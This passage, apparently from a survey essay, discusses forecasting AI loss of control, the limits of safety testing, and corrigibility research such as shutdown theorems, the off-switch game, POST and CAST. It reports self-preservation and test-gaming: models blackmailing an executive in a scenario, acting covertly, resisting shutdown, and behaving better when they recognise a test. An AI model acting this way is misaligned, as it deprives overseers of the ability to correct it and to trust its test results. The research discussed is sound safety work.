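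Trend lines are still the best way to forecast when a capability will arrive, at least over a year or two, but they are of little use for forecasting behaviour. AISI found that more capable models didn't consistently cheat more, so even a perfect forecast of capability would not have predicted how much each model cheated.

### Asking experts

Experts can weigh evidence that can't be plotted on a graph, such as how governments might respond. The best-known attempt to collect their views on extinction was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. For months, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars, exchanged arguments. Persuasive arguments could win prizes. Afterward, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, about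 an eighth as much. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

The two sides hardly changed each other's minds. The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to find out why they disagreed. After weeks of work, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute had picked participants for their opposing views, so an initial gap was expected, but its persistence shows that the available arguments did not settle the question, even for people paid to consider them.

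Waiting until 2100 won't settle the disagreement either. The experts' 3% chance of extinction implies a 97% chance of survival, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. Extinction would favour the experts by about eight to one, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

Some of the tournament's questions have resolved, but the results don't show which side to trust. The median expert expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems did it in July 2025. In a follow-up that year, the institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall on short-term questions, although both had underestimated AI progress. It found no relationship between forecasters' accuracy and how likely they thought extinction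 was.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that does better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

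Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Combining the experts' answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance doesn't reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065. The question was also about whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as whether it does. The Forecasting Research Institute had already corrected an earlier report after critics objected to how it handled a question of this kind. Being sure that a quarter of the panel will describe progress as rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance.

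Most of the progress in the panel's short-term forecasts, which covered about eight months, came in under three weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

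Expert forecasts of future progress also differ from extrapolations of the trend. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. That would take ten months at METR's doubling time since 2023, which is 131 days, or 16 months at the slower 2019 to 2025 doubling time of 196 days. Either rate gives a date in 2027, so the experts must have expected progress to slow considerably. They may be right, because trends do end, but the survey gives that view little support.

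People's impressions of AI can be wrong even about their own work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, yet afterwards the programmers believed they had been 20% faster. METR (2026) reports that more recent models do cause a material speed-up, but asking the programmers would not have been enough to establish either result.

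The panel said less about behaviour and control. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over 20 years. These answers are compatible with a serious risk of losing control, because someone can expect a good result and still put the chance of disaster at one in ten.

Forecasting works much better when the answers arrive soon. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, Agence France-Presse reported. That spring, an AI entry had come 33rd out of 1,130. Ben Wilson of Metaculus separately compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August and found a statistical tie.

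Contestants in such tournaments answer many questions, learn the results within weeks or months and can correct their habits. If two people gave chances of 3% and 0.38% to each of 1,000 independent events, the first would expect about 30 to happen and the second about four, so it would soon be clear who was closer. But loss of control of advanced AI would be a single event without close precedents. Skill in the Metaculus Cup is evidence of skill at similar questions, but no record shows whether it carries over to forecasting loss of control, for AI or human forecasters.

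### Multiplying premises

If nobody has a forecasting record on the whole question, dividing it into parts may help. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them. He divided the argument into premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

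| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
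| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The list covers all three kinds of forecast: capability in the first row, behaviour in the middle and control in the fifth. People who disagree can also use it to find where they disagree. For example, someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can put 5% in the third row and accept all the other numbers.

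The total is much less reliable than the list of premises, because small differences in probability compound over six premises. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.6 gets a total of about 5% (0.6⁶). With 0.8 the total is 26%, and with 0.9 it is 53%. In all three cases every premise is judged more likely than not, and few people can say whether their confidence in a claim about 2070 is nearer 0.8 or 0.9. Carlsmith raised his own total to more than 10% within about a year. Reviewers who used their own probabilities reached totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

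Dependence between the premises can matter just as much. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of the six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Each premise then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives about 5%. But the probability that all six are true is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is about 27%. The product is too low because each premise that turns out to be true makes it more likely that AI is hard to control, which raises the chance of the next one. If the first is true, the second has a 75% chance, and if the first five are true, the sixth has about a 90% chance.

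Carlsmith avoided this error in principle by making each estimate conditional on the earlier premises, but people find that hard in practice. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the reviewers, objected that someone who reaches the fifth premise has to imagine a world where four alarming things have already happened, and will tend to answer for today's world instead. This makes the total too low. Soares would also start by asking how many things have to go right, rather than how many have to go wrong. Six steps with a chance of 0.8 each give a risk of 26% if all six are needed for disaster, but 74% if all six are needed for a good outcome.

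A list of premises can also leave routes out. Carlsmith's total covers only catastrophes in which misaligned systems seek power. It doesn't include people handing over decisions until they can't take them back, which could happen even with systems that never seek power. If that had an independent 5% chance, the total risk would rise from about 5% to almost 10%. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on which routes and steps the writer lists, because adding a route can only raise it and adding a necessary step can only lower it.

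### Inferring from tests

Developers would rather measure behaviour than guess at it. The arithmetic for this is simple and looks reassuring. Suppose an agent fails at a rate p, where a failure might mean ignoring an order to stop. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a failure rate p of 0.0003 would have only a 5% chance of passing 10,000 trials without a failure. If an agent does pass them all, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no more than about 3 in 10,000. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

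A limit of 3 in 10,000 is not very low for an agent that does a million jobs, because it allows for about 300 failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester needs three million clean trials. That might be feasible for a short test, but not for projects that take an agent a week each.

The limit also applies only if deployment resembles the trials. We can't use ten thousand safe journeys on dry roads to set an upper limit on how often a car will skid on ice. This is the weak point of existing research, since none of the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed scored better than "caution" on external validity. The trials must also be independent. If a tester runs each of 100 scenarios 100 times, and the result depends almost entirely on the scenario, there are effectively 100 trials and the limit is about 3%.

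Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes tests less like real use even when the tasks look realistic to people. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. When one transcript of each kind was compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a group of people and 50% for random guessing.

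Models have improved at this since then. In November 2026 Uzay Girit and colleagues at METR had AI investigators explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the surroundings look fake or the task looks like bait. This is a particular problem for forecasts of behaviour. A model that recognised only alignment tests could act normally on every capability test, and its testers would see nothing odd in its scores.

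Models seem to act differently when they think they are being tested. When Claude Opus 4 wrote that it thought the blackmail scenario was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it thought it was in a test. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions. The training probably helped, but the drop overstates by an unknown amount how much it would help outside a test.

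Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. If 10,000 trials produce no failures, only 100 of them carry information about how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 0.03% to about 3%. If it recognises every test, the trials set no upper bound. The tester usually doesn't know which is the case.

A model that recognizes a test can behave better in it without planning to deceive anyone. It could have learned to be careful in situations that look suspicious, much as drivers slow down when they see a police car. It could also behave worse, if it treats an obviously artificial story as a game and does things it would not do to a real person. Test awareness therefore makes the rate of misbehavior in tests, high or low, a less reliable guide to the rate outside them, but it doesn't show that models are more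 dangerous than they look in tests.

A rise in capability also makes past trials a poor guide to future behaviour. A model that can't cause a particular kind of harm will pass every test for it, so 10,000 clean trials reflect its inability as much as its good behaviour. When its successor gains the ability, those trials no longer put an upper limit on the risk of that harm. Developers release new models every few months, so they often have no relevant trials for the change they most want to forecast.

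New circumstances can have the same effect without any new model. No number of clean trials of single agents could have set a limit on what the agents in the Hugging Face incident would do once they were exchanging messages. Developers can wait for the first few small failures, estimate the rate and repair the system, but that doesn't work for a failure that people can't reverse, because the first observation comes too late to help.

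### Deciding without a reliable number

People disagree about what to do when forecasting methods are this weak. The insurance argument of 2015 was that a modest investment in research is worthwhile even if the risk is small. This argument needs only a rough probability, but how rough depends on the cost of the measure. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by 2100. If the risk is 3%, the median expert's estimate in the 2022 tournament, the measure is worth up to 0.3% of the value one puts on avoiding extinction. If the risk is 0.38%, it is worth up to 0.038%. A measure that costs less than the lower figure, as a few research grants surely would, is worth taking on either estimate. If the cost falls between the two figures, as the cost of a long halt to AI development might well do, the decision depends on which estimate is right, and the insurance argument can't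 settle that.

The comparison with insurance is also weaker than it sounds. Insurers can set a fair price for fire cover because many thousands of houses have burned, so they know how often it happens. Nobody has such data for loss of control. And if one makes the loss large enough, say by counting everyone who might ever live, any probability above zero will justify any expense. Most people would take that as a sign that the argument is flawed.

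The *International AI Safety Report* says governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI can change quickly, so a government that waits for firm evidence may act too late to prevent harm, while one that acts on early evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary. The report's 2025 edition mentions ways to soften the dilemma, such as rules that take effect when particular evidence of danger appears, or rules that require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. With either kind of rule, governments would not have to name a probability now. But the first kind needs a test that detects the danger in time, and the second needs a test that can demonstrate safety. Both therefore depend on inferring from test results whether a model is dangerous, and evaluation awareness has weakened that inference.

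In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three ways to justify a probability: counting similar past cases, as insurers do; working it out from theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid strikes; and personal judgement. They argue that only judgement is available for AI, because there are no similar cases and no such theory. They don't think a good forecasting record makes that judgement trustworthy for very rare events, because the usual scoring rules hardly punish mistakes about them. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 0.01% overestimates it a hundredfold but loses only about 0.0001 points per question on a scale from 0 to 1, so a forecaster could make that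 mistake for years and stay near the top of the rankings.

They also object on political grounds. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and an expert's hunch isn't one, even when it is stated as a precise number. They prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that present estimates deserve little weight. Careful people who have read each other's arguments still differ by a factor of eight, or of more than 100, so a government would be foolish to base a policy on any one figure. But an estimate of 0.12% is as unreliable as one of 20%, and a government that does nothing because the risk is unproven is also acting as if the risk were low. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they don't propose doing nothing, and that burdensome restrictions need a stronger case than minor precautions do.

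Whether people will get useful warnings is still disputed. If failures grow gradually and people can recover from the early ones, a society can learn from them, as it did with aircraft and electricity, and has little need to forecast the worst case. But if the first serious failure is permanent, waiting to learn is the wrong policy even when such a failure is fairly unlikely. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both views, because people stopped the agents with no lasting loss of control, but only weeks after the first signs of trouble.

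## Designing systems that accept correction

If people could always stop or change a system, they could manage with much less accurate forecasts of its behaviour. But a corrigible system, one that doesn't resist correction or shutdown, is hard to build. A system that maximises a fixed goal has reason to stay on. Rewarding it for shutting down can instead give it reason to cause its own shutdown, perhaps by misbehaving until someone turns it off.

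### Why balancing the rewards fails

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out five requirements for a system with a shutdown button:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't try to stop anyone from pressing it.
- It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
- Any new systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

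The obvious design gives the system its normal reward if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward, r, for shutting down if someone does. Suppose its normal work earns a reward of 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. By giving up one unit of work, the system could lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

| Action | Expected reward | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
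| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5r | 7.5 | **10** | 12.5 |
| Make a press less likely | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1r | **8.6** | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Make a press more likely | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9r | 5.4 | 9.9 | **14.4** |

The system leaves the button alone only if the shutdown reward r is between 7.75 and 10.25. That range shrinks as the system loses less by interfering, and if it loses nothing, r has to be exactly 10. Developers would also have to keep adjusting r. If a large order doubles the value of the system's work to 20, a shutdown reward of 10 is far too low. Soares and colleagues prove in general that a reward that is too low gives the system a reason to prevent shutdown, and one that is too high gives it a reason to cause shutdown.

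They also reject adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. A system with a reason to stay on would still benefit from finding a way to do either that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They want a system that has no such reason.

Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argues for accepting one of the two faults. A system whose final goal is to be shut down could do useful work in exchange for being shut down afterwards. If it gained control of its off button, it would shut itself down, so the goal would work as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. But a system that couldn't reach the button might threaten people or do deliberate harm to make them press it. Goldstein thinks this problem is not so serious. Developers could promise never to reward threats, but the promise would be hard to keep, since they should shut down a dangerous system.

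Stuart Armstrong proposed a more flexible balance called utility indifference. *Corrigibility*, which he co-wrote with Soares and others, analyses a version in which the shutdown reward continually adjusts to equal what the system would expect to earn if nobody pressed the button. In the table, leaving the button alone would then be worth 10 and either kind of interference 9, whatever the probabilities. The paper proves that such a system obeys the button and won't give up any work just to change the chance of a press.

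Soares and colleagues also found that the system could exploit the compensation. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the system's work is worth 10 or nothing. If the system does nothing, its expected reward is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected reward without a press is 10, and the system receives the same amount as compensation after tails. The system gains by arranging its own shutdown whenever it is unlucky, which breaks the third requirement. They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix this.

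*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the negative results by proving that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements across a class of environments in which an agent can, among other things, switch itself off or permanently replace its rewards with a large constant. The proof covers agents that maximise the total of one reward, with later rewards counting for less, so designers can still try agents with several objectives in a strict order of priority. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. If stopping also outranks every task, a large order no longer makes the system more reluctant to stop.

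### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what she values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice at rate e, deferring is worth:

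0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 6 − 8e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 0.25. The robot should therefore leave its off switch working if she is wrong less than a quarter of the time, and bypass it if she is wrong more often.

A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to a human. If e is the chance that the human wrongly blocks the action, deferring is worth 10 × (1 − e), which is never more than 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, the robot never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They accept that bypassing a person can be right. For example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give her an off switch. This example is more troubling when the system is superhuman, because all adults might then be in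 the toddler's position.

The main objection is that the robot has less reason to defer as it learns. If it becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.25 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 9.75e, where e is her error rate. Deferring is then better only if she is wrong less than about 2.6% of the time, and few people are that reliable. The game also makes her decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it wanted to know and then decide for itself.

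One reply is that a robot which has learned what people want needs correcting less often. Even if it knew a person's values perfectly, it would still have some reason to listen, because the person might know a fact that it doesn't, such as that a bridge has collapsed. This reply is good if the robot's confidence is justified, but Soares and colleagues describe a case in which it isn't. Programmers tell a system to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. Because the system has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal and is unsure only how to achieve it, it would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and to resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

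The robot's uncertainty therefore has to cover the possibility that the developers described the goal wrongly. Making the robot less sure of everything isn't a good solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. Their analysis of the game is mathematical and covers a single decision, with no trained model. It also assumes that the robot already aims at the human's good. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls achieving this a difficult open problem in its own right.

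### Interruptions and informed users

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked in 2016 whether a system could learn from experience without also learning to avoid interruptions. For example, a robot might get a reward of 10 for mowing the lawn and 6 for sweeping the patio. On half its trips to the lawn, children are playing there, so its owner carries it back and it gets no reward. If the robot learns from the average reward it received, it will value mowing at 5 and choose sweeping. It might also learn to mow when its owner isn't looking.

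A method called Q-learning avoids this. It values a situation by the best action available there, even if the robot ended up doing something else, so the lawn keeps its value of 10. Orseau and Armstrong called such methods safely interruptible and proved that, given some limits on how often people interrupt, these methods eventually learn the same behaviour as they would without interruptions. They also tested them on simple learning agents. But as Hudson points out, the approach requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signal, so the robot doesn't represent its owner's interference as something it could prevent. Language models can read about their own shutdown, as the models in Palisade's experiments did, and the proof doesn't cover an agent that plans around being shut down.

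A system that stops on command can still be dangerous if its user doesn't know when to give the command. In 2023, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt defined a property called shutdown instructability that accounts for this problem. The system must obey a request to shut down, keep the user well enough informed to make the request when it would help, and be able to shut down without causing harm. If all three conditions hold, using the system shouldn't leave the user worse off on average than leaving it switched off, because she either lets it continue when that helps her or stops it without harm.

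The definition rules out an obedient system that hides bad news or talks its user out of pressing the button. The condition about information is the difficult one, because a user who, like Conitzer's ants, can't understand a system's plans may not know when to stop it, even if it reports honestly. Carey and Everitt's work is theoretical and specifies what a system should do more fully than how to train one to do it.

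### What Thornley's theorems show

The 2015 results were about systems that maximise expected reward. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. The First Theorem is that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences and doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the button.

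An agent could escape the theorem by having no preference about when it shuts down. The Second Theorem shows that this is rare for an agent with complete preferences, which, given any two options, either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley imagines an agent that can have a short or a long life and discover from zero to five facts in either, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long life. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, it can be indifferent about at most six of those pairs, so it must have a preference about at least 30. The Third Theorem adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the shutdown button later, and patience also makes an agent more useful.

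Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from the theorems. They describe what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop, but a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting in the street may still drop it when its owner asks. A request gives the agent new information, because people rarely ask urgently for a shutdown unless something is wrong. An agent that cares about human preferences may also object to defying a request even if it doesn't object to tampering as such. To argue from the theorems to catastrophe, someone would have to show that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or care very little about them, even after an emphatic warning.

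Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem of Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that would have performed perfectly on the training examples. In a new situation, most of those goals can favour staying on. But under that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no less likely than chance to steal an albino one, and present models generalise much better than that. They still don't always generalise as intended, as with the agent that ran past its coin.

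Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that future systems will resist a clear request. Thornley concludes more modestly that developers can be sure an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button only if they are sure it violates at least one of the theorems' assumptions. Training the agent to dislike tampering would make it violate one, but Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm the dislike was strong and general enough, because "tampering" is a complicated concept. It has to include manipulating a user into not pressing the button, for example, but not persuading her by doing good work.

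### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley's own proposal is to give up complete preferences. Someone torn between becoming a teacher and becoming a nurse may still be torn if the teaching job pays £100 more. She isn't indifferent between the jobs, because if she were, the extra money would decide the matter. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). When an agent has no preference between options, it chooses between them at random.

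Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and can either allow shutdown or spend its first step resisting it.

| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |

An ordinary maximiser expects 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 1.8 if it resists, so it resists. A POST agent compares the options separately for each possible lifespan. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips whether its life is short or long, so it allows shutdown, even though its goal is as misaligned as the ordinary maximiser's. Thornley intends POST as a safeguard in case alignment fails.

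Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies that an agent never gives anything up to change how long it will run. It therefore doesn't resist shutdown if resisting uses time or resources that it could have spent on its goal. Thornley thinks resisting nearly always does, but discusses exceptions. An agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button, so there should be several buttons. It might also treat surviving an attempt at resistance as evidence that it is powerful and will make more paperclips, which could make resistance look worthwhile. Thornley expects such attempts to use few resources and be easy to notice.

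Another worry is that a trader could lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of swaps until it had paid for something it could have had for free. The agent might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Philosophers disagree about whether sticking to a plan is always rational, but engineers only need to be able to build an agent that does it.

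Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested POST on trained models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their reward shrinks when a system keeps choosing the same length, so the system does best by varying the length at random. They trained simple agents that collect coins on a grid, and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language models were trained on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Qwen gave the longer option a probability of 99.5% before training and 48.7% afterwards.

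In the more important test, which the models hadn't trained for, they could delay shutdown only by accepting a lower score for every length of run. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the average probability of accepting a lower score to influence shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, this was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for each model, and afterwards on fewer than 1%. The models had evidently learned something more general than how to randomise their answers. But an agent that met Thornley's condition would never make this choice, and these models still gave it a sizeable probability. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length. The models were choosing between labelled options in a made-up game, so the results are weak evidence about how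 an agent would behave in the middle of a real job.

POST may also make agents less useful. Thorstad describes a grid where a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins, while a POST agent presses it only half the time, however many extra coins it could collect. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a robot that wouldn't go out of its way to recharge would be safe but not very useful. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they scored each agent against the best result for the length it had chosen, which hides this loss. Thornley argues that POST agents can still make long-term investments, such as giving up $1 now to earn $3 later. Hudson objects instead that an agent that ignores how likely each length is may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed.

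### Rewarding a system as if it had refused

Hudson's own method applies to goal changes as well as shutdown. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching a target. If it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown signals, it has a 50% chance of being stopped on the way. Taking a detour to disable the signals reduces the reward by 1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under Hudson's goal |
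|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse signals | **10** | 10 |
| Direct route, accept signals | 5 | **10 + a small bonus** |
| Detour, refuse signals | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept signals | 9 | 9 + a small bonus |

Under the original goal, the robot does best by refusing the signal. If its developers forbid refusal, the detour becomes the best option. Hudson lets the robot refuse without penalty, which makes the detour pointless, and then bases the reward for each action on what the robot would expect to achieve if it refused. Accepting and refusing would otherwise earn the same reward, so the small bonus makes accepting the better choice. The robot also gets its reward as soon as it chooses an action and doesn't consider later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future.

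Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, and that a system pursuing it performs as well before any correction as it would under the original goal. The proof covers nearly any goal that doesn't include preserving itself. It assumes that the system correctly predicts what refusing would have achieved, and that every other way of blocking a correction has at least a small downside for the system. In grid worlds, agents trained with Hudson's method accepted corrections that agents with standard training resisted. Language models prompted to pursue the new goal were much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid a shutdown.

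Following an instruction is weaker evidence than having learned a goal, since models can ignore instructions. The method also requires developers to give the system an effortless way to refuse correction and rely on the new goal to stop the system from using it. If training instils that goal imperfectly, the method may make resistance easier than it was before.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

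All these methods add corrigibility to a system that has some other goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility the only goal. The system's overriding objective would be to empower particular people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it. It would fetch coffee for a principal because she wanted coffee and could see and change what it was doing. It would protect itself only when that helped her keep control of it, so self-preservation would no longer be a reason to resist her.

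*0. CAST*, an overview of the same strategy, argues that corrigibility probably works badly as one goal among many. A system with the goals of being correctable and curing cancer has a reason to resist an order to stop looking for a cure. A system whose only goal is corrigibility has no such conflict. Paul Christiano had earlier suggested that training for corrigibility might also not need to be perfect, because a mostly corrigible system would help its developers find and fix the remaining faults.

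That hope depends on how the training goes wrong. Approval is easily confused with control, and a system that had learned to want its principal's approval might hide its faults to keep her happy. Nobody has proved results about the proposal comparable to the theorems above, partly because "empowering" someone is hard to define. For example, a system that gives a person money increases her options, but she may have less control if it also chooses what she reads. When Wiblin interviewed Max Harms in October 2025, there were essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers that tested the idea. This gap is serious because the whole case for the proposal depends on whether training can produce such a goal.

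### Whether corrigibility would survive self-modification

A system that can rewrite itself or build other systems could lose its corrigibility without resisting anyone. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore describes the aim as a switch that the system wants to preserve even if it can modify itself.

The version of utility indifference that Soares and colleagues analysed fails this test. They imagine a system that runs a construction site and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose that adding a function to halt the machines would take one unit of work. The system does better by one unit if it leaves the function out, whether or not anybody presses the shutdown button. This is because the compensation for a press restores the utility the system would have gained by carrying on, even if the machines keep digging. Soares and colleagues prove that such a system won't give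 up anything, however small, to make the things it builds obey a shutdown command. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it gives a system reason to act as if it held false beliefs, and so to take bad gambles.

A POST agent that makes an exact copy of itself would pass on its preferences about shutdown. Thornley argues that building a different kind of helper would be hard, because the agent would have to align the helper with its own goal, and that people could watch for such attempts. But in a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST by itself gives no guarantee. If creating helpers looked good enough for every length of run, the agent would create them, and they might resist shutdown. Hudson has an extension that passes corrigibility on to new agents, and argues that the method also removes the incentive for deliberate self-modification.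 The basic definition assumes a list of the actions that would create a system without corrigibility, which may be hard to draw up for an agent that constantly writes software.

Current models are most likely to lose corrigibility when their developers retrain them. Companies retrain their models constantly, and narrow training can have broad side effects, as it did in Betley's experiment with insecure code. A model that had learned to accept shutdown could stop accepting it after being trained to do better accounting. Researchers could check this fairly easily by training a model to be neutral about shutdown, then testing its neutrality before and after training it on something unrelated.

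### Obedience to the wrong people

A system that accepts correction may accept it from a thief with a stolen password, an employee with a grudge or a head of government who has just lost an election. The more corrigible developers make their systems, the more their behavior depends on who gives the orders. Machines that always obeyed their commanders would carry out orders that people might refuse. In August 1991, for example, officers of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the leaders of a coup, which soon collapsed.

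Developers could instead give a system values of its own so that it refuses terrible orders, such as those of a dictator. But it could then also refuse correction from a developer who has found a real fault in those values. To resist only the wrong people, the system would have to identify them reliably, and a system with faulty values would misjudge who they are.

Obeying shutdown commands is less dangerous than obeying other commands. Someone who can only stop a system can't use it as a weapon, although stopping the software that runs a hospital could still kill people. A developer could therefore let many people stop a system but require several to agree before anyone gives it a dangerous task, much as any passenger can pull a train's emergency brake but only the driver can drive. A system could also refuse an order and still let people switch it off. Thornley's proposal requires only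 that the system let people shut it down.

Corrigibility in the full sense of Soares and colleagues also requires the system to let its programmers alter it. Someone with that power can remove the system's refusals and then repeat an order it refused. No design for the system can settle who should have that power, so the answer has to come from company rules, laws and the security of the computers that hold the model.

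## Overseeing and verifying systems more capable than their overseers

The people who are entitled to correct a system also have to know when it needs correcting. This is hard if the system does work they couldn't do themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows their instructions or is safe to run.

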